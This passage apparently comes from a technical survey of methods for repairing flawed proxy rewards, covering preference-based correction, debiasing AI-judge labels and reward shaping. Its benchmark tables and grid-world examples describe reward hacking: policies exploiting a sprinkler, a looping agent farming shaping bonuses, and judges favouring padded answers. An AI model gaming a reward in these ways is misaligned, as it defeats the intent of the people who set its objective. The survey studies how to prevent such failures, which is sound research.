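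Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build this preference for lowering into their loss. Let $\tau_w$ be the preferred attempt in a pair and $\tau_l$ the other one, and let $g(\tau)$ be the total correction over an attempt. They divide the pairs into $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the original proxy agrees with the expert about which attempt is better, and $\mathcal{D}^-$, where it doesn't. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}} + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal{D}^-|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

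The first term is the usual preference loss. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the correction close to zero on both attempts when the proxy already ranks them correctly. When the proxy ranks them wrongly, the $\lambda_2$ term penalises changes to the preferred attempt's reward only, so it is easier to fit the label by lowering the other attempt's reward. Both weights shrink as preferences accumulate, so the correction can later raise rewards if that fits the data.

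Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that this can save many labels in a favourable case. Suppose there are $n$ actions, the proxy overrates one of them, and the best action comes second in the proxy's ranking. If the reference policy takes an action that is better than the overrated one, a single noiseless comparison is enough. If pairs are chosen at random, it takes $n/2$ comparisons on average to reach one that includes the overrated action, or 50 for 100 actions.

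The method can get stuck when the proxy underrates the best behaviour. If the judge scored detailed answers 0.5 instead of 0.8, lowering the reward for padded answers would leave concise answers with the highest reward. The trained policy and the reference policy would then both write concise answers, so no comparison would include a detailed one. Pessimistic simulators cause the same problem.

### Results on reward-hacking benchmarks

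The experiments used four simulated tasks in which training on the proxy produces bad behaviour.

| Task | What a policy trained on the proxy does | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Traffic control | Blocks the highway on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
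| Pandemic policy | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

The counts of simulated preferences are high because every attempt from one policy forms a pair with every attempt from the other. The 361 preferences come from only 38 attempts, so they contain less information than 361 preferences between separate attempts would.

After two rounds, reward repair had a higher true return than all the competing methods in three tasks. In traffic control, it matched a method that learned the whole reward from preferences. Two rounds used 722 preferences in each of the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 in the insulin task and 12,482 in the pandemic task. The repaired reward eventually produced policies better than the reference policy in all four tasks. The original results averaged three training runs, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more. With nine runs, reward repair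 beat every competitor by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of every task except traffic control. No competitor significantly beat it once preferences were available.

The competitors included the plain residual method of Cao and colleagues, which chose the pairs of attempts whose outcome was hardest to predict. The tomato task illustrates why it did poorly on these benchmarks. The proxy sends the agent straight to the sprinkler, so all the attempts to compare are trips to the sprinkler, some of which pass more tomatoes than others. The preferences raise the reward for tomatoes along that route, so the next policy takes it again and never visits the tomatoes in the other half of the grid.

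In their version of the residual method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the policies with PPO instead of the original's SAC, and in most tasks they used preferences between whole attempts instead of 50-step segments. Still, the explanation fits both sets of results. A policy trained on the robot priors gets close enough to the goal for comparisons between its own attempts to be informative, but one trained on the tomato proxy does not.

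When the whole reward was learned from about 1,800 preferences in the tomato task, the agent received reward every time it entered a square with a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed on one tomato.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested the choice of comparisons and the loss separately, and both changes seem necessary. Using the standard preference loss with comparisons against the reference policy made training less stable and lowered returns in all four tasks. In the tomato task, this loss raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the trained policy stopped exploring. With the new loss, the plain residual method still needed more preferences than reward repair in every task except traffic control.

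The quality of the reference policy mattered less. Results hardly changed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with one that had random weights. They conclude that it must cover behaviour that the trained policy neglects, but need not perform well. The method also worked better with pessimistic proxies than the detailed-answer example suggests. When the proxy penalised three of the nine tomatoes, the method needed more preferences but still reached near-optimal performance.

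Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Performance did not decline, and sometimes improved, in traffic control and the pandemic task. In insulin dosing, it eventually got worse, so a repaired reward can still be overoptimised. They recommend training for the same number of steps as during the repair. More training gives the policy time to reach behaviour that none of the comparisons included.

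### What the theory guarantees

The main theoretical result concerns regret, the total shortfall in true return compared with always using the best policy. It assumes that the true return of an attempt is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the dynamics are also known, the regret after $T$ rounds grows no faster than

$$C_1\, d\,\sqrt{T}$$

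apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds then at most double the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per round halves. Apart from the factor $C_1$, this matches the bound that Pacchiano, Saha and Lee proved in 2023 for a method that learns the reward from scratch. The theorem therefore shows that starting from a proxy does little harm in the worst case, but not that it saves preferences.

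The proof also requires a safeguard that the experiments left out. The theoretical version keeps a list of all policies that could still be the best, given the preferences so far. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy only if both are on the list and the comparison is informative enough. Otherwise, it compares the two listed policies that differ most on poorly measured features. $C_1$ sets how much less informative the usual comparison may be than this alternative. The safeguard would prevent the method from getting stuck on concise answers, but maintaining the list is not feasible for large neural networks.

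For the version without the safeguard, another theorem guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on how far each attempt falls short of optimal behaviour, comparisons between all possible attempts of the two policies, and a correction that fits every preference. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward and a limited sample of attempts, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The guarantee would also be very weak with a random reference policy.

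### Preferences from a vision-language model

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) gets preferences from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can interpret video, instead of from people. Gemini compares two clips of a simulated robot and picks the one that shows more progress on the task. A network learns a correction from these choices. The proxy is a short program written by another language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Unlike the fixed prior of Cao and colleagues, the program changes during training. GPT-4.1 mini writes several candidates at a time, and the one that agrees with the most preferences becomes the new proxy.

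With 500 preferences per task, this method reached an average success rate of 99.0% on seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 99.3% for the benchmark's own detailed reward. The program alone averaged 83% and the network alone 59%. In the button-pressing task, the program succeeded 59.3% of the time and the network 8.7%, while their sum succeeded every time. These averages come from three training runs.

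Gemini picked the clip with more progress in 51.5% of cases, picked the wrong clip in 15.0%, and expressed no preference in the rest, so about 23% of its expressed preferences were wrong. Training still succeeded, perhaps because many of these errors were unsystematic and the program supplied much of the reward's structure. But the method combines two proxies and uses no true labels. If Gemini consistently preferred clips that only looked successful, the correction would reinforce that mistake, and judging programs by their agreement with Gemini would favour programs that made the same mistake.

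### Showing the right action instead

An expert who sees a bad attempt can often say what the system should have done. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses these corrections as labels. The expert watches a short stretch of behaviour, picks a moment and names a better action.

They don't convert these labels into a corrected reward. Their system learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected future proxy reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and picks the action with the highest value. For an expert's action $a_L$, they add the loss

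$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_L,a)\big] - Q(s,a_L)$$

where $\ell$ is zero for the expert's action and a fixed positive margin for all others. The loss is zero only when the expert's action leads every alternative by at least the margin. Ordinary training on the proxy then spreads the effect to earlier situations, since a situation becomes more valuable if it leads to one where the policy now acts well.

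Jiang and colleagues labelled at most 1% of the steps, mostly with simulated experts. In the Atari game Boxing, combining the proxy with the expert's actions scored 61.5, compared with 2.0 for the proxy alone and 25.0 for the better of two methods that used only the expert's actions. The simulated expert scored 66.1. The proxy can also compensate for the expert's mistakes. In the three environments where Jiang and colleagues tested this, results remained good when random actions replaced fewer than a quarter of the expert's.

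In a small study with human experts, a simulated car learned to overtake at high speed from 500 labels. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the labels. A human may find it easier to name a better action than to compare two long attempts, at least when there are few actions to choose from. But the method produces no corrected reward that one could inspect or use to train another policy. The expert's labels also show which action is better, but not how wrong the proxy is.

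## Training on many AI labels and a few human labels

A language model can answer a prompt in far too many ways for an expert to name the best one, so people usually compare pairs of answers. They might compare a few hundred pairs, while an AI judge compares many thousands.

Some researchers first tried to do without the human labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) then compared training on AI labels alone with training on human labels alone. Google's PaLM 2 Large produced the AI labels, and the policy was a much smaller model from the same family. Human raters preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-trained policy. In direct comparisons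 between the two trained policies, raters preferred each equally often. In a test of harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the AI-trained policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained policy's.

Lee and colleagues also tried training on both kinds of label together, which did no better than training on human labels alone. More recent methods use the human labels to correct the AI labels instead of just combining the two.

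### Known biases of AI judges

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that Zheng and colleagues documented in 2023. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves.

The position bias depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues showed each judge every pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the two verdicts removes most of this bias without human labels.

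A bias toward length is harder to correct because people also tend to prefer longer answers. The AI-trained policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. A statistical adjustment for length lowered the AI-trained policy's win rate with human raters from 71% to 59%, and the human-trained policy's from 73% to 61%. Human labels can show how much more a judge favours length than people do, but a judge corrected with them will still favour length as much as people do.

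### Why pooling fails

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 70% of them. On 500 other pairs, labelled by both the judge and people, the judge prefers the longer answer in 71% and people do in 56%. (These numbers are invented.)

After pooling, the share of labels that favour the longer answer is

$$\frac{7{,}000 + 280}{10{,}500} = 69\%$$

which is almost the judge's own figure. With 100,000 AI labels, it would be even closer to 70%.

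Debiasing uses the 500 pairs to measure the judge's error and subtracts that error from the large sample:

$$70\% - (71\% - 56\%) = 55\%$$

The human labels alone already give an estimate of 56%, so the AI labels are only worth using if they make it more precise. That depends on how often the judge and people disagree on individual pairs. With 500 human labels alone, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. If the judge and people disagree on 15% of pairs, the lowest rate consistent with these numbers, debiasing reduces the standard error to 1.7 points, which would otherwise take nearly 900 human labels. If they disagree on 35%, debiasing raises it to 2.6 points, and using the human labels alone would be better. The break-even point is about 26%. This debiasing method is the control variate from earlier with its coefficient fixed at −1, so a coefficient closer to zero would avoid the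 loss.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to a training loss. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, DPO computes the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

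where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. The margin plays the part of the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model. If the label $z$ is 1, meaning that $y_1$ won, the loss is $\ell(1) = -\log\sigma(m)$. If $y_2$ won, it is $\ell(0) = -\log\sigma(-m)$.

Debiased DPO (DDPO) has four steps:

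1. Compute the average DPO loss on the $N$ pairs that only the AI judge has labelled.
2. Have the judge label the $n$ human-labelled pairs as well.
3. On those $n$ pairs, compute the loss with the judge's label $\hat z$ minus the loss with the human label $z$.
4. Subtract the average difference from the loss in step 1, and train the policy on the result.

In one formula, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

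The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets. Often it did not, for instance because the human labels come from an older public dataset. The weight is then

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI set}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human set}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI set}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{human set}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where the two distributions belong to the models that wrote the answers. A human-labelled pair counts for more if its answers are more typical of the AI-labelled set.

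The term in square brackets simplifies to $m_i(z_i - \hat z_i)$. It is zero when the judge and the person agree, so the correction changes the loss only when they disagree. If the person prefers $y_1$ and the judge prefers $y_2$, the correction pushes the policy to raise $m$. With 500 human-labelled pairs and 10,000 AI-labelled ones, each disagreement counts 20 times as much as an AI label.

The correction creates a risk that ordinary DPO doesn't have. The DPO loss flattens out as the margin grows, but the correction keeps lowering the loss at the same rate. A large network that memorises the few disputed pairs can therefore lower the loss without limit. The theory rules this out by assuming bounded rewards. In practice, one would need to stop training early or limit the margins.

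### What the DDPO guarantee assumes

Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward, compared with the best policy, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]$$

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\hat w$ is the estimated weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second term shrinks with more human labels or a better judge, and the third disappears when the weights are known exactly.

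The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that some policy in the set can represent the true reward, and that the reference policy gives every answer a probability of at least $\epsilon$. For long texts, $\epsilon$ is tiny. For example, a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$. This makes the bound far too large to predict anything about a real model, but the bound still shows which quantities matter.

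### Results for DDPO

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues took datasets with known labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. They compared DDPO with DPO trained on the pooled labels and with DPO trained on all the true labels. The last row of the table comes from a separate test, in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was the judge and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, took the place of the human labelers. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

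| Task | Starting model | DPO, pooled labels | DDPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small and large AI labellers | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The film-review figures are win rates against the starting model, scored by a sentiment classifier. The others are win rates against reference answers, scored by GPT-4o-mini or, in the last row, by Qwen3-30B, which also supplied the "human" labels.

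DDPO clearly beats pooling here, but the main tests imitate a biased judge poorly because they flip labels at random. Random flips mostly don't change the direction of training, as in the tests by Wilson and colleagues, so a policy trained on pooled labels would learn margins that are too small but mostly have the right sign. Some of DDPO's gain could come from moving the policy further in the same direction.

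None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the true labels for 20% of the pairs. That baseline matters because a 40% disagreement rate is well above the break-even point in the length example. The results also don't show how DDPO would do with only a few hundred true labels, since 20% of the summary dataset's roughly 93,000 training pairs is more than 18,000.

### What DIPO adds

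DDPO trains on a fixed set of answers and relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Its companion method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does neither. DIPO maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference policy's, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

At every update, the current policy and the reference policy generate new answers, and the AI judge estimates how often the current policy's answers win. DIPO then subtracts an estimate of the judge's error, calculated from the human-labelled pairs. It weights each of these pairs according to how likely the current and reference policies are to generate its two answers. The weights change as the policy changes, and DIPO clips any outside a chosen range.

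DIPO's main theoretical advantage is that its bound multiplies the error in the weights by the judge's error, so the product is small if either error is small. Xia and colleagues also prove that, with far more AI labels than human ones, DIPO's estimate of the win probability is as precise as any standard estimator's can be. But this result requires the judge's error to shrink to zero as the data grow, which doesn't happen if the judge has a lasting bias toward long answers. In that case, the correction can still be right on average if the weights are right, but maximum precision is no longer guaranteed.

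DIPO's experimental results are less favourable than DDPO's. AI models supplied all the "human" labels, because DIPO needs judgements on newly written answers. On summaries, DIPO's win rate was 71.7%, compared with 66.2% for the same method without the correction and 85.3% with all the true labels. A simpler offline version without the correction reached 73.1% and beat DIPO in four of seven comparisons. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate on summaries to 77.6%.

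### The same correction for image models

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same loss to text-to-image models. Its main experiments are more realistic because they use labels from people and from an actual AI judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. They also include training on the human labels alone.

The table shows results on PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. SD1.5 and SDXL are two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and FiFA-5K and HPDv2 are the preference datasets used for training.

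| Training labels | SD1.5, FiFA-5K | SDXL, FiFA-5K | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On FiFA-5K, debiasing matched training on four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, all methods scored about the same, so there was little for debiasing to improve.

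Pham and colleagues then held the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added more AI labels. With pooling, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With debiasing, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Adding AI labels no longer hurt, but it barely helped, presumably because the human labels now limited the score.

One result suggests that the correction is not the whole explanation. CLIP, an older image model, agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels should add almost nothing to the human ones. They didn't raise the score on SDXL, which was 22.57 with or without them. But on SD1.5, debiased training with CLIP's labels scored 21.90, well above the 21.76 for human labels alone. The extra weight that the loss gives to disputed human labels might explain some of that gain.

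The type of error matters too. Replacing Qwen's labels with randomly flipped ones at about the same error rate lowered the debiased score from 21.91 to 21.72, slightly below the score from training on human labels alone. As with learned corrections, a few human labels help little on other pairs when the errors have no pattern.

No people rated the final images. One evaluation used PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences. The other used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose the debiased model's images in about 57% of comparisons and those of the model trained on 5,000 human labels in 27–31%.

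The guarantee also requires that the judge was not trained on the human labels used to measure its error. If it was, it will agree with people on those pairs more often than on new ones, and the measured error will be too small. Someone who tunes a judge's prompt on human labels therefore needs separate labels to measure its error.

### Replacing the labels most likely to be wrong

Debiasing needs a random sample of human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead look for the AI labels that are most likely to be wrong and ask people to replace them. Their method repeats these steps:

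1. An AI judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each pair, the reward model computes the reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser. The pairs are sorted by this gap.
3. Where the gap is strongly negative, the reward model disagrees with the label, and the algorithm flips it automatically. People label the pairs next to this group, where the gap is less negative.
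4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between.

The boundaries come from the points where the sorted gaps change most sharply. After several rounds on a random quarter of the data, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset, and a language model trains on the relabeled data with DPO.

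Repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful pairs are both important. In a test on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the reward model's accuracy after five rounds was 87.7% with both steps. With neither, it was 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels, because the AI labels outweighed the human ones, as they did with pooling.

Xu and colleagues claim that their method beats full human labelling with 6–7% of the human annotation. That is still about 9,700 labels for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The figures below are win rates against the starting model.

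| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o + randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o + targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The "human" labels in this comparison were edited to match a reward model's rankings. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that didn't match the model's rankings, which was 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and the flipped labels did produce better policies. But the targeted "human" labels come from this edited set, so they depend on the full set of human annotations that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They are also probably easier for a reward model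 to learn than the less consistent choices of real people, because they all match another reward model's rankings.

The win rates come from an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues chose it because a GPT judge might favour policies trained on GPT labels, and they asked it to reward concise answers to counter its preference for long ones. But two AI models can still share a bias, which could give a policy trained partly on GPT-4o's labels an unfair advantage over one trained on human labels. The lead over full labelling is only 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR, and the sample of 4,000 test questions alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 0.8 points. The evidence that targeted labels beat the same number of random ones is stronger, at least on HH-RLHF, although the random labels were pooled rather than used for debiasing.

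Targeting can also miss errors that the judge makes consistently. In the running example, the judge always prefers padded answers, so a reward model trained on its labels will learn to prefer them too. Pairs in which the judge preferred a padded answer to a detailed one then have a large positive gap, and the method treats their labels as reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look most reliable, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. If 4% of those pairs contained this error, people would find about six mistakes and still agree with the judge 96% of the time.

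Targeted labels are not a random sample, so anyone who also wants to debias the judge would need to reserve some human labels for randomly chosen pairs.

### When the human labels no longer match the policy

In the running example, suppose people label 500 pairs of answers from the starting policy. The developer later replaces the AI-labelled pairs with new ones from the current policy but keeps the old human labels. The weights in DDPO must then correct for the difference between the two policies. The last column shows how many unweighted labels would give roughly the same precision.

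| Current policy (concise / detailed / padded) | Largest weight | What the 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 38% / 2% | 1 | 500 |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 25 | 196 |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 625 | 3 |

In the last row, a few pairs of padded answers dominate the correction, and one mistaken label among them could change the direction of training. In DIPO, only one answer in each pair comes from the current policy, so the effective number of labels falls less, but the 500 labels would still be worth only about 39.

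Weights for real text vary more than this, because a small change in each token's probability compounds over a long answer. If the current policy gives every token in a 200-token answer a 5% higher probability than the old one did, the ratio for that answer is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Clipping limits these weights but brings back some bias, because it reduces the influence of answers that have become more common. The proof for DIPO assumes that no weight is large enough to need clipping. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of answers that the old policy never wrote.

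When DDPO trains on fixed datasets, the policy can move to answers that neither dataset contains. The correction then measures the judge's error on answers the policy no longer produces. This doesn't show up as instability, because the weights stay the same throughout training.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem for reward models, which become less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers they were trained on. Instead of retraining the reward model, they had the AI judge score each new answer directly. When both methods used the same small judge, human raters preferred the summaries from direct scoring over those from training with a fixed reward model 60% of the time. Direct scoring keeps the judge's scores up to date, but measuring the judge's bias on the current policy's answers still requires people to label some of them.

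## Adding a dense proxy to a sparse true reward: weights, schedules and constraints

An expert's preference covers a complete answer. A robot or a game-playing agent takes many steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so its true reward is often zero until the last one. Checking for success may be easy, as when a program reports who won a game, but an untrained policy succeeds so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. A common remedy is to add a proxy that gives a reward at every step:

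$$\tilde r_t = r_t + w\,h_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward, $h_t$ is the proxy (researchers also call it a heuristic or shaping reward), and $w$ is its weight.

### How a small bonus can outweigh the goal

Imagine a grid of three by three squares. An agent starts in one corner and earns a true reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner, four steps away, which ends the episode. The proxy is 1 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal and 0 for every other step. With a weight of 0.1 and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are:

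| Behaviour | True return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps straight to the goal | 0.97 | 1.36 |
| Three steps forward, one back, two forward to the goal | 0.95 | 1.44 |
| Three steps forward, then back and forth forever | 0 | 5.12 |

The bonus for one step is only a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal, but the agent can collect it again and again. From the square beside the goal, finishing earns $1 + w$, while stepping back and forth earns

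$$w\gamma + w\gamma^3 + w\gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{w\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 49.7\,w$$

so looping is better whenever $w$ exceeds about 0.021. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit would be 0.27. A safe weight is therefore hard to guess, even in a grid with nine squares.

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes a similar problem in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. One hand-written reward gave 5 points for winning, 7 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each resource harvested. An agent trained on it learned to build workers, barracks and combat units, but in the paper's example it had still not won by time step 6,000. A proxy can also mislead without any repetition. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A bonus for walking like a human may keep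 it from finding a faster gait.

One safeguard is to add the bonus only to successful attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) did this by default when they fine-tuned a robot policy on one simulated task. A vision-language model scored the robot's progress between 0 and 1 from ten frames of each attempt, and they added this score to the environment's reward as the bonus, with a weight of 1. Training without the bonus took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rates. The final success rate, averaged over five runs, was 0.76 with the bonus and 0.69 without it.

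In the grid, this rule would stop the endless loop, but an agent that went back and forth until step 100 and then finished would still earn 3.7. The rule also gives no help before the first success, so it suits policies that already succeed sometimes.

### Potential-based shaping

The loop pays because the proxy rewards the step forward and doesn't penalise the step back. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to set the penalty so that the best policy stays the same. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each situation is, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

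$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the bonus adds the same amount to the return of every policy. The result also holds for episodes that never end, because $\gamma^T$ goes to zero.

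On the grid, a potential of −0.1 times the distance to the goal gives a bonus of between 0.100 and 0.103 for a step forward, depending on the square, and −0.098 for a step back from the square beside the goal. The bonuses total 0.4 for all three behaviours in the table. Going straight to the goal earns 1.37, the detour 1.35 and the endless loop 0.40, so the order is the same as for the true reward. Time limits can break the guarantee, because they can end an episode on a square with a non-zero potential.

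The ideal potential is the true return that the best policy would earn from each situation. The combined reward is then zero for every correct step and negative for every wrong step, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. But finding these values amounts to solving the task.

The proof is about which policy is best and doesn't cover how quickly training finds it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers have found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance. When Lee and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, it did no better than training on the true reward alone. They used the benchmark's heuristic reward at each step as the potential, which wasn't designed to measure how promising a state is. A carefully chosen potential might have done better.

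Potential-based shaping can't help a policy choose between complete answers when writing an answer counts as a single step. The episode starts at the question $x$ and ends with the answer, where the potential is zero, so the bonus is $-\Phi(x)$ for every answer. A constant like this drops out of the policy gradient. Giving each finished answer its own potential would break the condition that makes the proof work, and the bonus would become an ordinary judge score with all its bias. One could instead treat each word as a step and give potentials to partial answers. That may show the learner earlier which beginnings are promising, but it doesn't change the ranking of complete answers. In the running example, only the expert's grades could rank padded answers below detailed ones.

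### Shrinking the weight during training

A schedule starts with a large proxy weight and reduces it to zero, for example in a straight line over $K$ updates:

$$w_k = w_0 \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

The proxy is meant to lead the policy to the goal early in training, and the true reward is then meant to correct the proxy's errors. This assumes that the policy has found the goal by update $K$ and that the proxy becomes less useful as training goes on.

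*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) tested a schedule on 61 Atari games. The proxy was random network distillation (RND), a bonus for reaching screens unlike those the agent has already seen. Reducing the bonus linearly worked better than keeping it constant, but a method that automatically adjusted the balance between the bonus and the true reward beat the schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games this method shifted weight towards the true reward over time, but in some it did the opposite. In Carnival, the score jumped late in training as the weight shifted back towards the bonus.

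Behaviour learned under a high weight can also persist after the weight reaches zero. Suppose the agent in the grid has learned to loop and finishes with a probability of only 0.001 each time it stands beside the goal. Once the weight is zero, looping earns no reward, but the agent still reaches the goal in only about 5% of 100-step episodes. If a softmax policy chooses between finishing and stepping back, the gradient towards finishing is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of finishing. This factor is about 250 times smaller at $p = 0.001$ than at $p = 0.5$. More training can undo the loop, but if the run ends soon after the weight reaches zero, the final policy may still loop.

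Huang and Ontañón avoid this by applying the schedule to data collection instead of the reward. They train a main policy on the true reward alone and an auxiliary policy on the shaped reward, both from the same episodes. In one version, the auxiliary policy picks 95% of the actions for the first 800,000 steps, then its share falls to zero over the next million. Because each policy learns from actions the other picked, each update weights an action by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for it, clipped as in PPO.

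The main policy is not trained on the shaped reward, so it is not rewarded for copying a loop. A looping auxiliary policy can still be useful. In the grid, it would take the agent to the square beside the goal and keep returning there. If an untrained main policy picked 5% of the moves at random, the agent would reach the goal in roughly half of all 100-step episodes, which would give the main policy true rewards to learn from.

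Huang and Ontañón report that agents trained with action guidance learned almost as efficiently as agents trained on the shaped reward in all three µRTS tasks they tried. In the example where the agent trained on the shaped reward had not won by step 6,000, the guided agent was about to win at step 440. Early versions sometimes failed because the main policy trained on too many episodes with no true reward and settled on a few actions too soon. Huang and Ontañón fixed this by skipping updates on data without any true reward.

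### Learning where the proxy helps

A single weight treats the proxy as equally useful everywhere. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the weight depend on the situation and the action:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,h(s,a)$$

The network $z_\phi$ outputs the weights. Training has two levels. The lower level improves the policy on the combined reward $\tilde r$, and the upper level changes $\phi$ so that the resulting policy earns more true reward. To do this, the algorithm has to know how a change in the weights would change the policy. One of their three methods repeats these steps:

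1. Run the policy and record the true reward and the proxy at each step.
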